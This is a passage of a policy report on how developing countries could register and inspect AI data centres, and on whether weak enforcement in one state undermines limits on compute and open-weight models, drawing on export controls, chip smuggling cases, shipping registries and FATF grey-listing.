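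The foreign-owned site provides 2.16 million chip-hours a quarter. The company would need to account for only 68 per cent of them to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, but 99.7 per cent to rule out one of 10^22 FLOP, and few companies keep records that good. An operator could also spread a run over several quarters. Hiding 3 per cent of the 40 chips' time would be enough for a 10^22 FLOP run within three quarters, so the authority would have to add up the unaccounted-for hours across declarations.

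The records could be false. Re-running part of the recorded work would expose false entries, but this requires a trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to provide. They also doubt that an inspector could reliably tell one kind of work from another by power use alone, although temporary access to the operator's code would help.

These doubts matter less in a small country, where a local hosting company probably wouldn't run pointless calculations to distort power readings. Even a cheap power meter could at least show whether chips the company had declared idle were being used.

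Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions mostly involves sending text, which requires far less data. An operator could leave fast connections within a group of 128 chips, for example, but restrict traffic in and out of the group. The chips could still serve customers but could not usefully join a larger training run elsewhere. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

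But 128 chips alone could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 54 hours, 10^23 in 23 days and 10^24 in seven and a half months. The method could therefore help to prevent the largest training runs, but it could not enforce the draft treaty's lower limits.

A more elaborate option is to add a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A country with 1,040 registered chips would be unable to develop one itself.

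| Step | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Build the register | Clerks; customs, power and building records | Possible now |
| Check declarations | An engineer and electricity bills | Possible now |
| Count chips and install cameras | Engineers and a right of entry | Possible now |
| Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Trained interviewers and a law | Possible now |
| Account for chip-hours | Good company records | Useful for large runs, weak for small ones |
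| Restrict connections between chips | Network engineers and regular visits | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Locate chips remotely | Better-protected chips | Not proven |
| Re-run declared work | A data centre that all sides trust | Not available |
| Read chips' activity through secure processors | New hardware | Not proven |

Interviews deserve more attention than the unproven tools. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, and other agreements have used both. A 1,000-chip site may employ a few dozen people, several of whom will know roughly what the largest customers do. But in a small industry an employer could often guess who had talked, and an engineer fired for talking might have to emigrate to find another job.

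An inspector could not use anything in the table to determine whether a site was running a covered model. Restricting connections is designed to leave chips able to run models, and chip-hour records show only that the chips were in use. To monitor how people use a model, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping its weights inside secure, closely monitored data centres, but this is impossible once a developer has published the weights. An inspector would have to examine the files on the operator's machines and run a provenance test. Registration would at least give the authority a short list of places to do that.

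### The American rule on remote access

The US government already supervises some foreign data centres through the chips they buy. It had long treated rented computing power differently from exported hardware. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in another country.

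The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule of 16 November 2026, partly closes this gap. It requires a licence to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese and certain other companies. A chip supplier also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will serve such customers. Officials decide each application case by case.

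"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,840 (990 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which is 47 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s abroad without triggering this requirement and complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, which the draft treaty would ban.

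Morrison Foerster explains that data centres that share work as a single system count together, even if each is below the threshold. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A national register that listed sites one by one would not show which ones share work, so operators should have to report this on the registration form.

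The main new work for an operator in a developing country is checking who owns its customers, which continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Brazil bought its chips to serve local banks and later rented 800 H100s to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence for the change, whether or not it was a party to the original sale.

Data centres that were already serving such customers at this scale when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that date may lose access to future chip exports. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, but a language model trained on the same chips might require a licence. An operator therefore also has to know what a large Chinese customer is using the chips for.

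The Bureau says it requires a separate licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips are more likely to be diverted there. American companies are exempt only if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A local company in Jakarta may therefore wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city imports the same chips without one.

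The rule places no direct duty on host governments and gives them no information, though those that tolerate evasion could face consequences. Licence applications and monthly reports go to Washington, so American officials could know more about the chips in Malaysia than Malaysia's own regulator does. A government building a register could require operators to hand over copies of what they send, which would add little work for them. The terms may still change, as the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

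### Foreign-owned sites

The American rule constrains many foreign data centres more than local law does, because an operator that ignores it may be unable to buy more chips. A host government has to rely on permits, tax concessions and power contracts, and it has the most bargaining power before construction. It could make registration and inspection conditions of a company's land or electricity agreement. Adding them later might breach the company's contract or deter other investors.

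Companies will object that inspections expose trade secrets. An inspector walking through the building can see how the operator arranges its network, and chip-use records can show which customer is training a large model. Scher and colleagues themselves list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of verification. Most basic checks don't require secret information, though. An inspector can count servers, compare serial numbers and read a meter without looking at a screen. Companies could leave customers' names out of routine declarations and disclose them only to an investigator with a court order.

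The gap in expertise between operators and inspectors is harder to close. The operator's engineers run the site every day, while the national inspector may see such equipment four times a year. If the inspector asks for a list of active chips, an engineer can produce a convincing one that leaves out a whole room. Inspectors can do some checks without matching the engineer's knowledge, such as choosing servers at random, using their own meter, and comparing the floor plan with the building permit.

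An authority may need legal help from other governments to identify a data centre's users abroad. Suppose the foreign-owned site in the hypothetical country rents 300 chips to a company in a second country, which resells them to a user in a third. The host can name only the first customer. The authority could order the host to stop the service, but it would need help from both other governments to find out who had used it, and ordinary requests for legal assistance can take months. A release regime could speed this up by letting national authorities write to one another directly. The statute should also require each operator to appoint a local representative who can produce records, so that the building's manager cannot refer every question to head office.

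### National or visiting inspectors

National inspectors cost less per visit, know the language, can get a warrant from a local judge, and can return the next day. But they may have a conflict of interest, since the ministry that employs them may have spent years persuading the operator to invest. In the hypothetical country, the university is public, so one part of the state would be inspecting another. The other parties would have reason to doubt a clean report.

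Visiting inspectors would have more experience than national ones. Someone who opened servers in 20 countries a year would soon recognise an odd arrangement that a national inspector had never seen. Visiting inspectors would also have no stake in the taxes the operator pays. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already sends its own inspectors to declared chemical plants, while a national authority handles contact with each company.

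Foreign inspections are more sensitive at AI data centres, because the same building may hold a government's tax records or its citizens' messages. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the inspectors could include Americans and Chinese, and the draft also supports each country's separate efforts to check on the others. A ministry that had bought its own servers to avoid depending on either power might have to admit inspectors from both. Moving sensitive systems to a separate room before registration would reduce the risk, though a small data centre may have only one room.

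Scher and Thiergart argue that closer physical access can often make up for missing technical tools. This could help negotiators who want an agreement soon, but the earlier countries joined, the more intrusive the visits they would have to accept. Scher and Thiergart add that verification is easier when export controls keep AI chips in few countries, because fewer governments then need to take part. A developing country would be unlikely to welcome this, because it could be left with few or no AI data centres to register.

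The hypothetical country would do best to divide the work between national staff and visiting specialists. National staff would keep the register, check bills and visit the two covered sites every quarter. At three working days a visit, that is 24 days a year for each inspector, which a five-person authority could manage. The specialists would come once a year to open a random sample of servers and examine the chip-use records, and again if the national staff found something they could not explain. The law should let the specialists enter only with a national official present, but it should not let that official delay them, because an operator needs only a few hours to switch off a training run and delete its files.

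## Whether weak enforcement in one state defeats the regime

Even if the hypothetical country inspected its data centres perfectly, someone could still download a covered model from a server in a country that inspected nothing. Such a country is a weak link, meaning that its poor enforcement lets people elsewhere evade the regime. If one weak link could defeat the rules, the registers, blocks and visits of every other poor country would achieve little. One may well be enough to defeat limits on copying weights, but it usually isn't enough to defeat limits on large-scale computing, because a lax state without chips has little to offer an evader.

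### Goods that depend on the weakest contributor

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways separate efforts can combine to produce one. Suppose three states enforce a rule with 90, 80 and 10 per cent success. If the good depends on total effort, the result is the average, 60 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule it is 10 per cent, because the least effective state sets the level for everyone. Under the best-shot rule it is 90 per cent, because only the best effort counts.

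The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book, eradicating polio requires every country to take part, because the disease can spread again from any place where it survives. Slowing climate change depends on countries' total effort, so the result would change little if Monaco did nothing. A single capable country could build a system to deflect an asteroid.

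Hirshleifer showed that people neglect weakest-link goods less than other public goods. A member that does less lowers the level for everyone, including itself, so it can't free-ride on the others' work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

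This prediction assumes that every member can contribute. Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries could not eliminate smallpox by themselves, so success depended on help from others. That help was hard to finance, even though the worldwide benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the costs.

The prediction also assumes that every member wants the effort to succeed. Every government wanted to be rid of smallpox, but a government that sees open-weight models as its best chance of having its own AI might be glad if the regime failed.

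### Copying weights

Keeping a covered model out of everyone's reach is close to a pure weakest-link good, meaning that the state with the weakest enforcement largely determines the result. One lasting public source can supply the world, since people can download a small model in an afternoon even on a slow connection. The source doesn't need a large data centre, because with peer-to-peer file sharing, downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another and the first host has to send out little more than one full copy.

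If each of *n* states independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to 190 states, where *p* is the chance that a state lets a lasting public source appear in a given year.

| Chance that each state fails in a year | At least one of 190 fails in a year | At least one fails within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | Over 99.9% |
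| 0.1% | 17% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 9% |

To keep the yearly chance of a failure in any of the 190 states below 5 per cent, each state could fail only about once in 3,700 years, and no government enforces anything that well. The likelihood of failure elsewhere also weakens the incentive that Hirshleifer described, because a state's effort decides the outcome only if all the others succeed. If each of the other 189 states has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that they all succeed is only 15 per cent.

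The model is crude, however. It treats failures as independent, but many states might rely on the same incomplete list or faulty detection tool. In the extreme case where all states failed together or not at all, the chance of a failure would be 1 per cent instead of 85. The model also gives every state the same chance of failing, although states differ. If 150 of them each had a 0.1 per cent chance and the other 40 each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure would be 89 per cent. Making the 150 perfect would lower it only to 87 per cent, while improving the 40 to a 1 per cent chance each would lower it to 42 per cent.

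A failure also matters only if someone exploits it. If people exploited one failure in ten, a 1 per cent chance of failure would become a 0.1 per cent chance of an exploited failure, and the yearly chance of at least one across all states would fall from 85 per cent to 17 per cent. One in ten may be too high for an obscure model, but it is probably too low for a famous one, since people who want to publish it will look for a state where they can.

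A lasting source of restricted models need not be in a poor country. The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site founded in Sweden in 2003, survived a police raid in 2006 and the conviction of its founders in 2009. Weak enforcement in one state hardly matters for models that developers have already published, because copies exist in many countries.

How much damage weak enforcement in one state does depends on the harm the regime is meant to prevent. Some harms, such as sexualised images or crude online fraud, grow with the number of users, so the combined enforcement of all states matters. Suppose blocks stopped half of the would-be users in each of 190 equally large countries. If one country's block then failed completely, the number of users worldwide would rise by about 0.5 per cent. But if a skilled group could use the model to make a biological weapon, it would need only one copy. A regime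 could therefore tolerate weak enforcement in some states when harm grows with the number of users, but to prevent harm that requires only one copy, it would have to stop the model's release.

### Large-scale computing

A lax state matters much less for computing unless it has many chips or can get them. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would take almost 20 years on the 16 chips at the hypothetical country's university, and just under four months on the 1,000 H100s at the foreign-owned site. Whether this country could undermine limits on training therefore depends on one commercial lease.

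Most of the world's AI chips are outside developing countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world total.

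The formula therefore covers fewer states. If only 30 had enough chips to matter, a 1 per cent chance of failure in each would give a 26 per cent chance that at least one failed, and a 0.1 per cent chance in each would give a 3 per cent chance. Regulators could also watch 30 states far more closely than 190.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to advanced AI development has to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China alone would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. But that developer would need money, engineers and thousands of chips, so it would more likely be in a rich or middle-income country than in a very poor one.

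### Where restricted chips have gone

American limits on selling AI chips to China offer a test of whether restricted activity moves to states with lax enforcement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on reported diversions with one based on the number and size of sellers inside China. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The reported cases alone come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

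Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the reported diversions, and both involve Southeast Asia. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, believes its findings almost certainly understate diversion.

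Trade records also support this. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ, but rarely by this much.

Malaysia has since begun to enforce controls. In 2025, under American pressure, it began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country. On 15 October 2026 customs officers at its main airport seized 30 AI servers that a syndicate had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). They had seized 72 others in June. The October shipment was worth about 0.4 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records.

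None of this shows that smugglers prefer the weakest governments. Singapore has one of the world's most capable governments, yet AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that prosecutors there charged a fifth person in November 2026 in a fraud case involving 917 servers. None of the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security singled out for diversion risk is low-income. Smugglers need freight links and companies that can plausibly order thousands of chips. An order of that size from a country with five computing sites would immediately look suspicious.

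The American smuggling case that Gomes cites, worth at least $160 million, is poor evidence that chips are diverted through states with lax enforcement. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* names no country through which the chips passed on their way to China and Hong Kong. Prosecutors allege that buyers posed as customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", so enforcement failed inside the country that had written the rules.

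The Super Micro case also suggests that inspectors can be deceived. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an indictment alleging that the company's auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, after the real machines had been sent to China and replaced with non-working dummies. In December, just before a visit by the US Commerce Department, a recording allegedly captured a Taiwanese broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, while a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. If a large American company and the US government could be misled this way, a national inspector who visits four times a year should at least check that a sample of the servers works.

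In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models in data centres there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). The work did move to another country, but American law still generally allowed renting chips this way, so better enforcement by Malaysia would not have stopped the engineers.

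Epoch AI notes that China does not prohibit the sale of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Smugglers can change their route whenever one transit country tightens its checks, as long as China, the largest buyer, lets the market operate openly.

### Ships, flags and ports

International shipping has operated for decades even though some states enforce its rules weakly. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a state, which registers the ship and must enforce safety and pollution rules on board. Owners can choose almost any flag. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage, mostly for foreign owners, and earn fees for doing so.

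Some shipowners clearly choose a flag to escape the rules. After 2022, many tankers carrying Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions moved to small registries such as Gabon's. In a similar way, a small state could sell a license to a hub that hosts covered models and promise not to inspect the hub's files. The state would then profit from being the weak link, so Hirshleifer's reason for expecting little free riding would not apply.

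A poor country's ship registry can still enforce the rules well, though. European inspectors have long placed Liberia's ships among the better performers. A private company based in Virginia runs the registry, so the quality of enforcement depends little on the Liberian civil service.

Other states can also act when the flag state does not. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Inspectors pay most attention to ships that have a bad record or whose flag state has one. They can detain a ship until the owner repairs it, and ban it after repeated detentions. They apply the same standards to ships whose flag state never ratified the rules.

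In a release regime, model hubs, chip suppliers and large cloud companies could do the checking that ports do. A hub could check every upload against the international list, whatever the uploader's country. A chip supplier could refuse to sell to a buyer who would not say where the chips were going, and a cloud company could apply the same customer checks to firms from every state, including those with weak enforcement. The hypothetical country would then need to do much less itself, because companies under other governments would catch many of the cases its five officials missed.

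Port controls work only on people who need to use a port that enforces them. Like cargo ship owners, owners of AI chip clusters depend on a point where controls can be applied, because they have to buy chips from one of a few manufacturers and will want newer ones within a few years. But people can send a file of weights from one private computer to another without going through a hub. Weights are therefore likely to escape controls the way the tankers under small flags do, which can trade for years between ports whose authorities welcome them.

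Port inspection also burdens honest companies. A well-kept ship registered in a country with a poor safety record gets more inspections, and a careful start-up in a country with a poor record on AI could wait longer for a hub to approve its models. The governments that control the ports also set the inspection priorities. For AI, those governments would mostly be the United States and China, which could use the checks for purposes other than the regime's.

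### When a powerful state refuses

The weak-link argument depends on a covered model already existing, and poor countries do not make such models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026) cites a count of 59 significant AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, and one each from France and Britain. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

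Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China's government has the power to stop these releases but has not judged the risk of models such as Kimi K3 to be unacceptable. The government also has reasons to let the releases continue, since they put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and challenge American companies' prices. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to China's own interests could change the government's position, but none had done so by August 2026.

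If China or the United States stayed outside the regime, a single company there could legally release a new covered model and make it available in all 190 states the same day. In Hirshleifer's terms, the supply of new models follows the best-shot rule, because the strongest release determines what is available to everyone. Poor countries could then only block and remove copies, which the developer would be free to replace.

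| State that does not enforce | What it could supply to evaders | Whether others could work around it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor state with 16 AI chips | A public copy of an existing model | For hubs, yes; for private copying, hardly |
| Poor state with a foreign-owned site of 1,000 chips | The same, and training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months | For the chips, largely, through the supplier and the site's owner |
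| Trade hub such as Malaysia or Singapore | Possibly tens of thousands of diverted chips | Partly, through export licences and customs checks |
| United States or China | New frontier models, and a main hub to publish them on | No |

Who can fix an enforcement failure also depends on whether the state is unable or unwilling to enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, or at least hold back developers outside it. No group of poor states could do the same to China. A government that cannot enforce the rules may also accept help, whereas one that refuses has usually decided that open-weight releases serve its interests.

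Weak enforcement in one state would matter more if the United States and China both joined. New covered models would then reach the public mainly through theft, leaks or a developer in a third country, and whoever held the file would need somewhere to host it, which a state with weak enforcement could provide. Even so, a thief could share the file privately without any state's help. The strongest safeguard against a leak is the security of the few companies that hold the weights, nearly all of which are in those two countries.

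## Pressure and sanctions on states that fall short

Poor enforcement in a country with few chips may do little harm to a release regime, but other governments could still press that country to improve. Nobody has settled the penalties, though proposals for limiting advanced AI give some idea of them. Scher and colleagues would begin with inducements, such as security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If those failed, the coalition could use "standard tools such as economic sanctions", as well as visa bans.

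Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement to limit training. Finke expects them to press other states to sign too, because the risks would threaten people everywhere. A signatory that broke the agreement might face sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council. Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, and the United States and China could each veto any Security Council measure against themselves. Most material penalties would therefore fall on smaller states.

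### From peer review to sanctions

The measures in the table run roughly from the mildest to the harshest.

| Measure | Who could impose it | What the hypothetical country could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Experts from other parties | Officials' time, and some credibility after a critical report |
| Listing (public naming as deficient) | The parties jointly | Reputation; easy dealings with suppliers and investors |
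| Cuts in aid | Donor governments and development banks | Grants and cheap loans, perhaps for unrelated purposes |
| Refusal of chip licences | Mostly the United States | New chips for its data centres |
| Loss of model access | Developers, or their governments | Closed models that its ministries and companies use through an API |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Individual states or the Security Council | Export markets and links with foreign banks |

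How soon a sanction would be felt depends on who is affected. A university could wait a year for new chips, but a tax office that relied on a closed model would notice within minutes if the model stopped.

Sanctions can also target companies rather than states. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese AI companies. (The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology.) A White House official had accused Moonshot AI of secretly using American models to train its own. If Washington imposed financial sanctions on Moonshot, a data centre in the hypothetical country that paid Moonshot for the right to serve Kimi K3 might find that its bank refused the payment, even though the country's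 government had broken no agreement.

### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The closest precedent for listing comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and names countries whose controls are weak. FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* justifies naming them on the grounds that global safeguards are "only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures". It also states that the public warnings are meant to put pressure on governments.

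A country can come under review if a FATF member nominates it, if it stays out of FATF's regional bodies, or if it does badly in a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries assess its laws and how well they work. In the round of evaluations that produced most of the current list, a country could come under review because of its rules if it was rated poorly on at least 20 of FATF's 40 recommendations, or on three of six central ones. It could also come under review because of how well those rules worked in practice, if its effectiveness was low on six of 11 goals, or low or moderate on nine, with at least two of them low.

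A copied statute therefore does not protect a country from review.

Under the process described in FATF (2025), the country has a year to fix the problems, with support from FATF and its regional body. If it makes too little progress, a regional group drafts an action plan in consultation with the government. The government makes a high-level political commitment to finish the plan by an agreed date, and FATF adds the country to its "grey list". Officials then report regularly to the regional group, which meets the countries under review three times a year. Once the country has completed the plan, experts visit to check that the reforms will last, and FATF's 40 members decide by consensus whether to take the country off the list.

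Six countries left the grey list in June and October 2026. The table's dates come from FATF's *grey list* (2026) and FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a page kept by Finland's financial supervisor.

| Country | Joined the list | Left the list | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 1 year 8 months |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 2 years |
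| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 4 years |

The table leaves out the countries that are still trying to get off the list. Haiti and South Sudan have been on it since June 2021, and Syria and Yemen since February 2010. FATF decided in June 2014 that Syria and Yemen had carried out their action plans at a technical level, but security conditions have kept its experts from making the final inspection visit in the 12 years since.

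The October removals left 18 jurisdictions on the FATF list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are rich, and none has its own seat in FATF.

In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to relieve pressure on the poorest countries. Reviewers now give priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, up from an earlier guideline of $5 billion (FATF, 2024). A least developed country gets priority only if FATF's members agree that it poses a significant risk, and even then it may have two years to improve instead of one. FATF expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists, but the first evaluations under the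 new rules began only in late 2025, so it is too early to check.

Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, thought the easing of pressure on poorer countries should come with higher standards for the financial centres that handle much of the world's illicit money, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). The same applies to AI, since the largest reported chip diversions involved trade hubs and an American server maker, not poor states with weak ministries.

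### What a listing costs

The FATF grey list carries no official penalty. FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to the countries on it, and warns them against cutting off whole classes of customers. But a bank may drop clients in a listed country to save on compliance costs, and investors may treat the list as a quick guide to risk.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was put on the gray list. Foreign direct investment, share and bond purchases, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 per cent of GDP. They used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method called lasso to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for,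 such as American interest rates and a country's own growth.

In the quarters around each listing, money began to leave before the announcement, which suggests that local investors expected it. Inflows dropped sharply and then recovered. Unrecorded flows rose slightly, so some of the money may have moved to informal channels, but the rise was too small to explain the fall in inflows.

Earlier studies had mostly found smaller effects. According to Kida and Paetzold, Kudrle found that listing had little systematic effect on 38 tax havens, and Balakina and colleagues found no effect on bank inflows in 126 countries. Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer international payments.

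In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) give a newer and smaller estimate, with inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They tried to isolate the effect of publishing the decision and left out whatever banks had already done during the evaluation, so the total cost to a country that FATF finds deficient is probably higher. They also found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen account relationships they have closed.

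Suppose the hypothetical country's GDP is $60 billion a year, or $15 billion a quarter. The newer estimate implies that inflows would fall by $195 million to $390 million per quarter while the effect lasts, and the IMF paper's estimate implies a fall of $1.14 billion. The five-person AI authority would cost $150,000 a year. A finance minister who expected an AI listing to cause losses close to this size would fund the authority.

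An AI listing probably would not have these effects, at least at first. Banks avoid listed countries partly because their own regulators can fine them for handling dirty money, but no regulator fines a bank for lending to a country with unregistered data centres. Chip suppliers and cloud providers are the most likely to respond, since they can face penalties under export-control law. Replacing the hypothetical country's 1,040 registered chips would cost about $32 million at 2025 prices, a sixth of the lowest estimate for one quarter's lost inflows. Losing access to foreign cloud services could cost it more.

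Donors might also reduce aid. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by De Koker and colleagues that associates grey-listing with lower development aid and less lending from multilateral banks. A government could then lose money for clinics because of a failure by its telecoms regulator.

### Whether listing produces reform

The best-known case that the FATF list works is a 2019 article by the political scientist Julia Morse, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. It found that listed governments were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF required. Morse argues that banks enforce the list by treating it as information about risk and reducing their lending, which gives the government a reason to act. In Morse's data, bank inflows to listed countries were around 15 to 16 per cent lower, though only ten of the 39 countries in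 that part of the study had been on the list.

FATF's overall record also looks good. By October 2024 it had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence agency, SAMIFIN. Of those 112, 85 (about three-quarters) had made the required reforms and left the process. Some of the 85 would have reformed anyway, but the figure alone does not show how many.

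Leaving the list also does not prove that a country has less money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial pressure, not crime. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that have real economic costs. An AI list could easily have the same result.

### American pressure on Malaysia

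Even without a treaty, the United States has already pushed a developing country to police AI hardware. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked his country to track every incoming shipment of advanced Nvidia chips. In early July Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

On 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry announced its permit rule for American AI chips, with immediate effect. The ministry did not have to wait for parliament because the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 has a catch-all clause for goods not on the national control list. A country without such a law would have needed months, and the American rule might have come first.

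In October 2025, Malaysia and the United States signed a trade agreement in which Malaysia agreed to align with export controls that the United States adopts on its own, and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. The United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 per cent, after threatening 25 per cent in July. Critics in Malaysia objected that the agreement tied the country to rules that another government could change.

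The US Supreme Court struck down those emergency tariffs in February 2026, which weakened one source of pressure. American control over chips did not depend on tariffs. Malaysia still faced a separate licence requirement from the Bureau of Industry and Security in November 2026, despite its permits and customs seizures.

Washington may have had good reason to put pressure on Malaysia, because many chips seem to have passed through the country on their way to China. But a country on the Financial Action Task Force's list has a written plan and a procedure for getting off it, while Malaysia has to wait for the US Bureau of Industry and Security to change its decision.

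Malaysia also had more to bargain with than most developing countries would, because American companies have built large data centres there. The hypothetical country has one foreign-owned site with 1,000 chips. If a coalition that included both the United States and China put pressure on the country, it could not turn from one supplier to the other.

### Losing a model without breaking a rule

A country can lose AI services without being accused of anything. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order led Anthropic to disable both models worldwide.

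The order applied to every foreigner, regardless of their government's enforcement record. If a ministry in the hypothetical country had been using Fable 5 to sort tax records, it would have lost access at the same moment as a hostile intelligence service, without first being given a year to improve or a plan to complete.

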